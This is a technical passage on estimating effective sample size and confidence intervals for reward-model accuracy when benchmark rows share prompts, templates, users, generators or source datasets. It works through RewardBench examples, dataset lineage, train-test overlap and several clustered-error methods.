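Templates are the most obvious common source. A developer might write "Explain [topic] to a [number]-year-old" and fill in the blanks 50 times. A reward model that favors answers too advanced for children could then fail on many of the 50 rows. OpenAI built part of InstructGPT's training data in a similar way. Contractors wrote an instruction with several example queries and answers, and OpenAI turned an instruction with K examples into K rows, each with a different example as the one to answer. Those rows were demonstrations rather than preferences, but developers can multiply preference prompts the same way or by asking a language model to paraphrase them.

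One user's prompts also tend to resemble each other. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI accepted at most 200 from any one user. (The paper also gives the limit as roughly 200 per organization, which is stricter if several users work for the same company.) The reward model's validation set had 14,399 customer prompts, an average of 27.96 per customer, so about 515 customers wrote them. With one outcome per prompt and a ρ of 0.01 within customers, the cap keeps the design effect between about 1.3 and 2.9, depending on how unevenly the customers contributed. If one customer had supplied 5,000 of the prompts, the design effect would have been more than 18.

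Responses can also share a source when the same language models wrote them. In Lambert and colleagues' listing of RewardBench, 290 of the 358 rows in the ordinary chat section compare just three pairs of language models. One group of 100 rows compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. A reward model that favors GPT-4 Turbo's formatting could get nearly all of those rows right without judging the content. Adding more prompts for the same three pairs would not show how accurate the reward model is on other models' responses.

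A single model can write both the prompt and the responses in a row. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes a training set of 81,973 preference pairs, of which 59,539, or 73 percent, come from a family of synthetic datasets called Magpie. To make these pairs, a Llama model receives only the text that normally precedes a user's message, so it writes the message itself. It then writes several responses, and a reward model called ArmoRM labels one as chosen and one as rejected. If a developer held out some of these rows as a test set, the prompts would all look different, but the same few models would have produced the prompts, responses and labels.

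### One problem in six programming languages

RewardBench's reasoning section has 984 coding rows, 164 in each of six programming languages, and they all descend from the same 164 problems. Each row pairs correct code with buggy code from HumanEvalPack, which *OctoPack* (2023) introduced. HumanEvalPack is based on HumanEval, a set of problems handwritten for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

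People wrote every version of each HumanEvalPack problem, so the rows aren't automatic translations of one another. But a reward model that misinterprets a function's specification can still fail on that function in every language. RewardBench has no published figure for the correlation between versions, so the table below shows a range of values for a reward model with 95 percent accuracy on both code and mathematics.

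| ρ between versions of a problem | Effective number of coding rows | Interval for coding accuracy | Interval for the reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | ± 1.4 points | ± 1.2 points |
| 0.2 | 492 | ± 1.9 points | ± 1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 281 | ± 2.5 points | ± 1.6 points |
| 1 | 164 | ± 3.3 points | ± 1.9 points |

The reasoning score is affected less because Lambert and colleagues weight code and mathematics equally, and the section's 447 mathematics rows don't belong to these families. The score's variance is a quarter of the sum of the variances of the code and mathematics accuracies. If all rows were independent, the smaller mathematics set would contribute more than half of the score's variance.

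Translating rows into other human languages also creates groups of rows that share a source. *M-RewardBench* (2024) translates RewardBench's rows into 23 other languages and measures whether a reward model still prefers the same response as in English. Gemma-2-9B had higher average accuracy than Llama-3-70B but was less consistent across languages.

The measure of consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It would be a mistake to use it as ρ. Suppose a reward model has accuracy p in both languages, and the better response is equally likely to come first or second. The kappa for which response it prefers is then

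κ = 1 − 4p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

A model with 90 percent accuracy has a κ of 0.64 even when its errors are independent, because it usually picks the better response in both languages. To find ρ, the analyst should compare the model's errors instead of its choices.

### Datasets built from other datasets

RewardBench draws on at least seven earlier datasets, some of which draw on older ones. For example, some of the prompts it takes from LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, originally came from Alpaca, a popular training set. Most developers don't trace these connections, and until recently hardly anyone had mapped them systematically.

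*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 83 popular post-training datasets. Language models read each dataset's documentation, papers and blog posts to identify its sources, then did the same for each source. The system discarded any supposed source newer than the dataset built from it and sent uncertain cases to people for review. The resulting map has 430 datasets and 971 links. *OpenDataArena* (2025) had described a similar system a few months earlier.

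The map shows that a developer can include the same rows twice without noticing. One mathematics dataset, Fast-Math-R1-SFT, combined two sources without accounting for the fact that one contained the other, and 5.3 percent of it was redundant. Another dataset, open-instruct-v1, was 46.48 percent redundant. Of the 83 datasets, 17 had redundancy above 1 percent. Li and colleagues counted only exact matches of the instruction, input and output, so these figures exclude any reworded copies.

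These datasets mostly contain instructions and answers rather than preferences, so the percentages don't carry over to preference data. But a preference dataset that takes its prompts from them would inherit the repetition in those prompts. The map also shows only which datasets include others, not which rows came from them, so an analyst would still need row-level IDs or text matching to group the rows.

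### Calculating effective sample size from lineage

The calculation starts with a table of each row's ancestors, with separate columns for prompt, template, user, generator and source dataset. The analyst then finds the closest ancestor that each pair of rows shares and assigns the pair a correlation, with higher values for closer ancestors. These correlations form a matrix R, which has one row and one column for each data row and ones on the diagonal.

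If every outcome has variance p(1 − p), the variance of the measured accuracy is p(1 − p) times the sum of R's entries, divided by n². Dividing p(1 − p) by this gives

effective sample size = n² / ΣᵢΣⱼRᵢⱼ

When the rows form equal clusters, this is the same as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose a test set has four rows, two of which are siblings from one template with a correlation of 0.6. The other two are unrelated to anything else, so

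| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries add up to 5.2, and the effective sample size is 16/5.2, or 3.08.

A plain average gives the siblings half of the total weight, although they hold less than half of the information. The most precise weighted average uses weights proportional to the row sums of R's inverse, and its effective sample size is

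effective sample size = ΣᵢΣⱼ(R⁻¹)ᵢⱼ

The four rows have an effective sample size of 1/1.6 + 1/1.6 + 1 + 1, or 3.25. Each sibling gets 19 percent of the weight, and each of the other two rows gets 31 percent.

The plain formula is right for an ordinary accuracy figure. Reweighting gains little here, and it moves the figure from accuracy per row toward accuracy per family. The two can differ if the reward model does better on large families. The weights can also be negative when ancestries overlap. Suppose row A shares a template with row B and a generator with row C, each with a correlation of 0.6, and B and C are unrelated. The best weights are then two thirds each for B and C and minus one third for A, so getting row A right would lower the reported accuracy.

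If both correlations were 0.8 instead, no three outcomes could have that correlation matrix. An analyst who fills in R by hand should therefore check that it has no negative eigenvalues. The problem can't arise if the ancestors are nested (for example, every prompt belongs to one template and every template to one source) and closer relatives always have correlations at least as high as more distant ones.

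#### A test set with templates

The fictional test set of 3,000 rows has 500 prompts from 10 sources. Suppose the 50 prompts in each source came from 10 templates, 5 from each. The correlation is 0.3 between rows with the same prompt, 0.1 between rows with different prompts from the same template, and 0.01 between rows that share only a source.

R has nine million entries, but the analyst only needs to count relatives. Each row has 5 relatives with the same prompt, 24 more from its template and 270 more from its source. Each line of R therefore adds up to

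1 + 5 × 0.3 + 24 × 0.1 + 270 × 0.01 = 7.6

so the effective sample size is 3,000/7.6, or 395, and the interval is plus or minus 3.9 points. If nobody had recorded the templates, the analyst would have treated the 24 template relatives as sharing only a source. The effective sample size would then have come out at 551 and the interval at plus or minus 3.3 points.

#### Estimating the correlations from errors

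The correlations should come from the reward model's own errors. For each level of ancestry, the analyst takes all pairs of rows whose closest common ancestor is at that level and finds the share on which the reward model got both rows wrong. If the overall error rate is q, and d is the share of pairs with both rows wrong, the correlation is approximately

ρ = (d − q²) / [q(1 − q)]

For RewardBench's code rows, suppose a reward model makes 48 errors in 984 rows, so q is 4.9 percent. The 164 problems contain 4,920 ordered pairs of rows. The errors could fall in several ways:

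| Pattern of the 48 errors | Pairs with both rows wrong | Estimated ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 problems, one language each | 0 | −0.05 | About 984 (treating ρ as 0) |
| 16 problems, three languages each | 96 | 0.37 | 346 |
| 8 problems, all six languages | 240 | 1 | 164 |

The method fails if the analyst extends it to every pair in the test set, including those with no known common ancestor. Deviations from the measured accuracy sum to zero, so their products over all pairs, including each row with itself, do too. The estimated entries of R would then sum to zero, and the formula would give an infinite effective sample size. The analyst therefore has to treat some pairs as unrelated, with a correlation fixed at zero, and estimate the other correlations relative to them. If one company wrote all the prompts, for example, the analyst can't tell from the test set how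 much that company's habits affect accuracy. Estimates for the highest levels are also unreliable when there are only a few sources.

### The same calculation in evolutionary biology

Biologists have a similar problem when they compare species. Closely related species share inherited traits, so 49 species provide less evidence about evolution than 49 independent observations would. Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, credits the formula that uses R's inverse to a 2008 paper by Cécile Ané. She applied it to a family tree of 49 mammals and got an effective sample size of 6.

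Biologists can derive R from the tree. In a common model, a trait drifts at random, and the correlation between two species is proportional to how long their ancestors were the same species. Preference data have no such theory, so the correlations have to be estimated from errors. Overlapping ancestries also cause problems in R, partly because datasets can merge, while the tree in this model only branches.

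Bartoszek's regression effective sample size measures how much independent information the species contain overall, not just how precisely they determine an average. It adds up the part of each species' variance that the other species can't predict. For the four rows with two siblings, it gives 3.46 instead of 3.25 or 3.08.

An older biological formula would be far too optimistic for accuracy. Bartoszek describes a 1994 method by Smith, which divides a trait's variance between levels such as families, genera and species, multiplies the number of groups at each level by that level's share, and adds up the results. In the fictional test set with templates, the shares are 1 percent for sources, 9 percent for templates, 20 percent for prompts and 70 percent for individual rows. Smith's formula gives

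10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.09 + 500 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.7 = 2,209

Calculating the variance of an average instead requires dividing each share by its number of groups, which gives the 395 calculated above. The 3,000 rows may well contain a lot of distinct information, but most of it doesn't help determine the reward model's overall accuracy.

### Grouping rows by similar text

Many datasets don't record which prompts descend from a common source, so the analyst has to infer this from the text. One method counts the runs of words that two prompts share. Another compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The analyst chooses a threshold, links every pair of prompts whose similarity exceeds it, and treats all prompts connected by a chain of links as one cluster.

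#### Chains of links

A low rate of false links can merge most of a dataset into one group. A prompt about sorting a list in Python may resemble one about sorting a list of recipes, which may resemble one about cooking for a family, and all three would end up in the same group. The 500 prompts in the fictional test set form 124,750 pairs. If 0.4 percent of these pairs are linked by accident, each prompt has two false links on average. If those links are scattered at random, they would join about 80 percent of the prompts into one group. The problem grows with the dataset, since at the same error rate each prompt in a set of 5,000 would have an average of 20 false links.

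Overly large groups can make the interval too narrow, so using them is not necessarily cautious. To calculate a clustered standard error, we add up the deviations from overall accuracy within each group and square the totals. In a group that contains nearly all the rows, these deviations almost cancel out. If the 500 prompts were unrelated and the analyst mistakenly merged 400 of them into one group, the interval would typically be about 40 percent too narrow. If all the rows were in one group, the deviations would cancel completely and the estimated standard error would be zero.

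Requiring every pair of rows in a group to be similar, not just neighbors in a chain, prevents most of these mergers. It can also split a genuine family whose first and last members are no longer similar.

#### Similar text without similar errors

Prompts can resemble each other simply because they share a subject. Kaur compared prompts from two safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the method, and about 0.06 to the user queries. A similarity threshold that works for ordinary queries could therefore link large parts of a safety section, whether or not the prompts have a common source.

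Even prompts that differ by one word can have independent or opposite outcomes. RewardBench takes 154 prompts from the XSTest dataset that a chatbot should refuse, and 250 that it should answer although they contain an alarming word. "How do I kill a process?" would belong to the second type. A reward model that prefers a refusal whenever the prompt contains "kill" will get this one wrong and a nearly identical request for help with a murder right, which makes the outcomes of the two rows negatively correlated.

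Long prompts can also match on stock phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) screened training prompts for overlap with benchmarks, but did not count shared single words because generic academic expressions would have flagged too many long writing prompts. Unless two prompts matched exactly, it required them to share both runs of words and a specific detail, such as a quoted title, a named person or organization, or a long reference text. This rule is good at finding copies of one prompt, but it is designed to exclude prompts that share only a template or type of task, so an analyst who used it to form clusters would miss most templates.

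#### Similar errors without similar text

Some rows from a common source show no sign of it in their wording. An English prompt and its Indonesian translation have almost no words in common, although a multilingual embedding may place them close together. One user may ask about taxes, poetry and football, and one generator may write all the responses to hundreds of unrelated prompts. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for lineage, since a documented link between datasets survives rewriting and reformatting that can destroy textual similarity.

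Documentation also has gaps, and the map in *Tracing the Roots* can't include sources that a dataset's creators left out. It's therefore best to start with the recorded ancestors and then use text similarity to look for unrecorded connections.

#### Trying several thresholds

No threshold is correct for every dataset, so the analyst should report the interval at several of them. The table below shows roughly how this would look for the fictional test set with templates if each looser threshold merged the rows exactly one level higher. Its intervals are what clustered standard errors would give on average.

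| Threshold | What the groups correspond to | Number of groups | Rows in each group | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Individual rows | 3,000 | 1 | ± 1.4 points |
| Very strict | Prompts | 500 | 6 | ± 2.3 points |
| Strict | Templates | 100 | 30 | ± 3.2 points |
| Loose | Sources | 10 | 300 | ± 3.9 points |
| Very loose | The whole test set | 1 | 3,000 | ± 0 points |

The interval widens as the groups include more rows that are truly related, then collapses when all the rows are merged. Real thresholds won't follow the levels this neatly. Reporting the size of the largest group next to each interval helps, because a narrow interval with one huge group means that the grouping has failed. If the interval stays about the same over a wide range of thresholds, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If it keeps widening, the developer can check a sample of the newly merged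 rows for a common source. The widest interval isn't necessarily the best, since differences between sources only matter if the accuracy figure is meant to cover new sources.

### Overlap between training and test rows

Test rows that share a common source widen the error bar on a reward model's accuracy but don't bias the accuracy itself. Training rows related to test rows can inflate the accuracy, because the reward model may have learned the answers to those particular prompts, and a wider error bar doesn't correct for this.

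If a fraction f of the test rows share a source with training rows, and training on those related rows raises accuracy on the affected test rows by g points, overall accuracy rises by f × g points. With a quarter of the test rows affected and a gain of 10 points, a reward model would score 2.5 points too high.

A preference training set can overlap considerably with the benchmark used to test it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues learned from the RewardBench team that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. They then ran the team's matching script, which looks for common runs of 7 to 13 words or word fragments, on their own data and two other popular preference datasets.

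| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

Prompts in Preference 700K match 800 prompts in a benchmark of 2,985 rows, or up to about 27 percent of the rows. A seven-word match can be a common phrase, so some of these matches are probably coincidental. The cleaned version of Skywork's own data has 92 percent fewer matching training prompts than the first version, but only 32 percent fewer matching test prompts, because a single remaining training prompt is enough to match a test prompt. The number of matching test prompts is more relevant to inflated accuracy.

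The two Skywork reward models scored slightly higher overall on RewardBench after retraining on data without the overlap. The smaller model went from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger from 93.8 to 94.3. Some section scores fell, including a drop of 1.5 points on harder chat for the larger model. Removing every pair with a matching prompt gave almost the same results. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's criteria for a good answer. This is plausible because pairs can share a prompt but have different responses or opposite preferences. The paper gives only one result for each model and dataset, so the gains of about half a point could also be due to chance in training.

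The experiment therefore shows that prompt overlap doesn't always inflate accuracy, but not that it is harmless in general. Overlap would be more worrying if the training set contained the same responses with the same labels.

The RewardBench team suspected that the overlap arose because Llama 3.1 405B, which generated the prompts for one of the Magpie datasets, may have been trained on prompts that also appear in RewardBench and then reproduced them. If so, no list of source datasets would have revealed the overlap, which the script found by comparing text.

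Documented lineage can reveal overlap that a developer wouldn't think to look for. Li and colleagues found that the training set Caco-1.3M contained 37.95 percent of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark. Caco-1.3M's creators had not added Omni-Math directly. The problems came from other datasets they had included, one of which contained 79.48 percent of the benchmark.

The best protection is to separate training and test rows by family before training. InstructGPT's split by user did this, so the validation set measured accuracy on new users. A developer who wants to measure accuracy on new templates should split by template, and one who cares about new sources should hold out whole sources. The screening in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* removed only 27 of 12,999 training prompts because it left similar tasks and templates in place. Such screening is reasonable for measuring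 performance on new examples of familiar tasks, but not for measuring performance on unfamiliar tasks.

A clean split between training and test data doesn't make the test rows independent of each other. The standard error for accuracy on InstructGPT's validation set still needed to be clustered by customer, because each customer had contributed many prompts.

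## Intervals for one kind of grouping

Once a developer has decided which rows belong together, they can calculate the interval with any of four methods if there is only one kind of group, such as prompts, and outcomes in different groups are independent. The methods differ most when there are few groups, so a small dataset that can be checked by hand is useful for comparing them.

Suppose a reward model scores four rows for each of five prompts:

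| Prompt | Rows correct out of 4 | Accuracy | Rows correct minus 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100 percent | +0.8 |
| B | 4 | 100 percent | +0.8 |
| C | 3 | 75 percent | −0.2 |
| D | 1 | 25 percent | −2.2 |
| E | 4 | 100 percent | +0.8 |

The model is right on 16 of the 20 rows, or 80 percent, an average of 3.2 correct rows per prompt. The naive standard error is √(0.16/20), or 8.9 percentage points. But three of the four errors are on prompt D, so the outcomes don't look independent.

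### Estimating ρ by analysis of variance

Analysis of variance compares how much accuracy varies between prompts with how much outcomes vary within them. For J prompts with m rows each, where pⱼ is the accuracy on prompt j and p the overall accuracy, the two measures of variation are

MSB = m Σ(pⱼ − p)² / (J − 1)

MSW = m Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (n − J)

If prompts made no difference, MSB and MSW would be about equal, because the accuracies would differ only by chance. The estimate of the intraclass correlation is

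ρ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1)MSW]

In the example, MSB is 1.7/4, or 0.425, and MSW is 1.5/15, or 0.1, so ρ is 0.325/0.725, or about 0.45. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.45, or about 2.34, so the 20 rows are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones and the standard error is 13.7 points.

If prompts have different numbers of rows, each squared difference in MSB is multiplied by its own prompt's row count, mⱼ, and (n − Σmⱼ²/n)/(J − 1) replaces m in the formula for ρ. The design effect uses m̃, the average cluster size that gives large clusters more weight.

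For right-or-wrong outcomes, statistical software often reports a different ρ, based on a logistic model. It is the share of variation in the log-odds of being right that lies between clusters. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF*, a comparison of methods for medical trials, gives the formula as σ²/(σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance between clusters. This ρ is larger than the correlation between the outcomes, so it doesn't belong in the design-effect formula.

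The share of variance in log-odds that clusters account for can be much larger than the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests in which that share was 30, 50 and 60 percent. The correct standard errors were about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones. Given the cluster sizes, those ratios imply correlations of about 0.08, 0.13 and 0.21. With 12 rows per cluster, using 0.3 as the correlation instead of 0.08 would give a design effect of 4.3, when the correct value is about 2.

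Combining sections of a benchmark can also inflate ρ. When *Who Gets Named* compared two sets of prompts, the design effect was 3.83 calculated within each set and 5.35 calculated across both. The second calculation was higher because it counted the difference between the sets as variation between prompts. A reward model may likewise be far more accurate on safety than on difficult chat. If the benchmark's sections are fixed, the analyst should estimate ρ separately within each.

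### The clustered standard error

A clustered standard error doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The analyst subtracts the overall accuracy from each outcome, adds up these deviations within each prompt, squares the totals and sums them:

clustered standard error = √[Σⱼ(Σᵢ(Yᵢⱼ − p))²] / n

If a reward model gets most of a prompt's rows right or most of them wrong, the deviations mostly have the same sign, so their squared total is large. In the example, the squares of the totals in the last column of the table above add up to 6.8, so the standard error is √6.8/20, or 13.0 points.

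This figure tends to be too low because the analyst measures deviations from the sample's own accuracy. Prompt D pulls that accuracy down toward its own, so its deviation is smaller than it would be from the true accuracy. Multiplying the variance by J/(J − 1) corrects this on average when clusters are equal in size. With five prompts, the factor is 1.25 and the standard error rises to 14.6 points.

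The same 20 rows now have three different effective sample sizes:

| Method | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered, without correction | 2.13 | 9.4 | 13.0 points |
| Analysis of variance | 2.34 | 8.5 | 13.7 points |
| Clustered, with J/(J − 1) | 2.66 | 7.5 | 14.6 points |

The analysis of variance and the corrected clustered error give the same estimate of the variation between prompts and differ only in the variance they use for a single outcome. The analysis of variance estimates it as 0.181, while the naive formula uses 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Multiplying 0.181/20 by the design effect of 2.34 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 14.6 points, the same as the corrected clustered figure. The pair-counting formula for lineage gives a ρ of 0.375, and hence the uncorrected design effect of 2.13. With 500 prompts, these differences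 would be negligible.

The clustered standard error also works when some prompts have near-duplicate rows and others have varied ones. Mandujano Reyes shows that it agrees on average with a model that has one random effect per cluster, as long as every pair of rows within a cluster is equally correlated. A large gap between the two results therefore suggests that a single ρ doesn't describe the data well.

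#### Measured ratios

Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic's models on three question-answering tests. Squaring the ratio of the clustered error to the naive error gives the design effect.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by naive error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
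| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, while MGSM has ten translations of each question. MGSM's design effect implies a ρ of about 0.28. RACE-H has only 3.3 questions per passage, which helps explain why its correction is so small.

Newer studies have also found large ratios. The design effect of 5.90 in *Who Gets Named* corresponds to a ratio of 2.4, and the design effect of about 40 in *DiagnosticIQ* to a ratio of 6.3. For ten repeated verdicts on one item, Zhang and Martinez found a median ratio of 2.7 across 42 combinations of model, instructions and data.

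None of these tests uses preference data, so the ratios show only how widely the correction can vary.

### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. For clustered rows, the analyst draws J prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the rows of each prompt drawn, and calculates the accuracy. A prompt drawn twice counts twice. After several thousand repetitions, the interval is the range spanned by the middle 95 percent of the accuracies. Lin and colleagues used this procedure when comparing training methods.

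Five prompts allow only 5⁵, or 3,125, equally likely sequences of draws, so we can calculate the result exactly. The accuracies have a standard deviation of 13.0 points, the same as the uncorrected clustered standard error. The interval runs from 50 to 100 percent. The upper end is 100 percent because about 8 percent of the samples contain only prompts A, B and E. Prompt D is missing from 33 percent of the samples.

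Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, because the clustered formula gives the same standard error with less computation. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a convenient formula, such as a median margin or a headline score that weights several sections. For a headline score, the analyst can resample prompts within each section and recalculate the score each time.

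A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the rows within each sampled prompt. In the example, this raises the standard error from 13.0 to 14.4 points. Each prompt's measured accuracy already includes chance variation from having only four rows, and resampling the rows adds that variation again. The extra variation can compensate for having few prompts, but it makes the interval too wide when there are many prompts with only a few rows each.

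### A hierarchical Bayesian model

A hierarchical model gives each prompt its own accuracy and assumes that these accuracies come from a common distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use a version suited to right-or-wrong outcomes:

θ ~ Beta(1, 1)

d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

θⱼ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

rows correct on prompt j ~ Binomial(mⱼ, θⱼ)

Here θ is the average accuracy across all prompts of interest, θⱼ is the accuracy on prompt j, and d controls how similar accuracy is across prompts. In this model, ρ equals 1/(d + 1), so a small d means accuracy differs greatly between prompts. The first two lines are priors, which describe what values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The prior for θ makes every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent equally likely.

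Eliminating the θⱼ algebraically leaves a beta-binomial distribution for each prompt's number of correct rows, the kind of model Kaur recommends for red-team tests. Bowyer and colleagues then draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors and weight each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair. They resample the pairs in proportion to these weights and take the middle 95 percent of the θ values.

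For the five prompts, this model gives an average accuracy of about 74 percent and an interval from roughly 44 to 94 percent. The average is below 80 percent because five prompts aren't enough to outweigh the prior completely. Under the model and its priors, θ has a 95 percent probability of being in the interval.

The model also improves the estimates for individual prompts. With θ at 0.8 and ρ at 0.45, it estimates 38 percent instead of 25 for prompt D, and 95 percent instead of 100 for each perfect prompt. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each estimate combines the prompt's own rows with information from the others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses partial pooling in tests that stop questioning a model about each item once the results are precise enough. The overall estimate then stays stable even when items have very different numbers of responses.

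Because θ averages over prompts rather than rows, this model estimates accuracy per prompt, which can differ from accuracy per row.

A similar model without priors can fail to detect clustering. When Mandujano Reyes fitted one to weakly clustered right-or-wrong data using the R package lme4, it sometimes estimated the variance between clusters as exactly zero, which gave the same result as a model without clusters. lme4 reports this as a "singular fit", and analysts who see this warning should check the result against a clustered standard error.

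### Too few clusters

With only five prompts, any estimate of the uncertainty is very imprecise. Prompt D contributes 4.84 of the 6.8 total in the clustered calculation, or 71 percent. Without it, accuracy would be 94 percent, the corrected standard error would be 6.3 points, and the estimated ρ would be exactly zero. The standard 95 percent interval for ρ, which is only a rough guide for right-or-wrong outcomes, runs from about 0.03 to 0.90, so the design effect could be between 1.1 and 3.7.

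The J/(J − 1) factor makes the estimated variance right on average, but any single estimate can still be imprecise. An interval of ±1.96 standard errors will be too narrow whenever the sample contains unusually similar prompts. *GYROval*, citing an econometrics guide, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and puts the actual error rate of a nominal 5 percent test at 8 to 12 percent with 11 to 20 clusters.

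#### Wider multipliers

The simplest remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for 5 clusters, 2.26 for 10 and 2.06 for 25. For the fictional 3,000-row test set with ten sources and a ρ of 0.01, the interval widens from ±2.9 points to ±3.3 points.

In the five-prompt example, the t-based interval is plus or minus 40 points, which extends well past 100 percent. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, avoids impossible values by putting an effective sample size into the Wilson formula. The effective sample size includes the wider multiplier:

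adjusted effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × (1.96/t)²

For the five prompts, this is 8.5 × (1.96/2.78)², or about 4.3, less than the number of prompts. The table compares the resulting interval with the others.

| Method | 95 percent interval for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Naive formula | 62 to 98 percent |
| Clustered error with J/(J − 1), multiplier 1.96 | 51 to 109 percent |
| Clustered error with J/(J − 1), multiplier 2.78 | 40 to 120 percent |
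| Wilson formula with adjusted effective sample size | 35 to 97 percent |
| Bootstrap of whole prompts | 50 to 100 percent |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | 44 to 94 percent |

The lower limit ranges from 35 to 62 percent depending on the method, but collecting more prompts would help far more than using a better formula.

#### Corrected variance estimators

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, compare three versions of the clustered variance, called CV1, CV2 and CV3. CV1 is the most common, and for a simple average it is the version with the J/(J − 1) factor. CV3 is based on the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time. For a simple average,

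CV3 = [(J − 1)/J] Σⱼ(accuracy without cluster j − p)²

Leaving out A, B or E lowers accuracy in the example from 80 to 75 percent. Leaving out C raises it to 81.25 percent, and leaving out D raises it to 93.75 percent. The formula gives a standard error of 14.6 points, the same as CV1. All three versions are identical for a simple average when the clusters are equal in size.

The versions differ when one cluster is much larger than the others. Suppose one of 220 annotators labeled 20 percent of the rows. CV1 increases the variance by less than half a percent, because its correction depends only on the number of annotators. CV3 divides the large annotator's total deviation by 0.8, which increases that annotator's contribution to the variance by about 56 percent. CV3 therefore accounts better for how far a dominant annotator pulls the overall accuracy toward their own.

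MacKinnon and colleagues report that CV3 usually gives the most reliable tests, though it can be too cautious. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) also finds CV3 more reliable than CV1, especially when clusters differ greatly. A developer with a few prolific annotators should therefore use CV3 even if the total number of annotators looks large.

#### The wild cluster bootstrap

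MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including the wild cluster bootstrap in most analyses. To test whether the true accuracy could be, say, 60 percent, the analyst subtracts 0.6 from every outcome to get its deviation. The analyst then flips a coin for each cluster and, if it lands on tails, reverses the signs of all the deviations in that cluster. Repeating the coin flips many times shows how far the average deviation, measured in standard errors, would stray from zero by chance if the true accuracy were 60 percent. The confidence interval contains every accuracy that the test doesn't reject.

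The method changes the sign of all the rows in a cluster together, which preserves their correlation. It can't produce a 95 percent interval from five clusters, because there are only 2⁵, or 32, patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives an equally extreme result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.25 percent, so a test at the 5 percent level can never reject. With six clusters, the minimum falls to 2/64, or about 3.1 percent.

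*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) proposes versions of the wild cluster bootstrap that use the jackknife. These refinements make little difference when there are many clusters of similar size, so a developer with 500 prompts and six rows per prompt can safely use an ordinary clustered standard error.

### Testing the intervals on simulated data

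A 95 percent interval should contain the true accuracy in about 95 percent of repeated samples, a property called coverage. Researchers can check coverage by simulating data with a known true accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies and, for each accuracy, generated 200 datasets of each size. For clustered questions, they generated the data from the hierarchical model above and compared several methods for computing intervals, including the naive formula, the clustered standard error, the bootstrap and the Wilson formula. Only the hierarchical Bayesian model had correct coverage at every sample size. The clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests.

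The design of the main experiment guaranteed that the Bayesian model would succeed. If the true values come from the same priors and model that an analyst uses, Bayesian intervals have correct coverage on average, apart from computational errors. The experiment is more informative about how badly the other methods do. Clustering isn't the only cause of their poor coverage, since the naive 95 percent interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time even with 100 independent questions.

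Bowyer and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong prior for θ. In some runs they concentrated the true accuracies around 17, 50 or 83 percent, and in others they fixed them at 50, 80 or 95 percent. The Bayesian model's coverage stayed close to correct. But in all of these tests, the accuracies of individual clusters still came from a beta distribution, with d drawn from the same prior as before, so the results don't show how well the model works when clusters vary in some other way.

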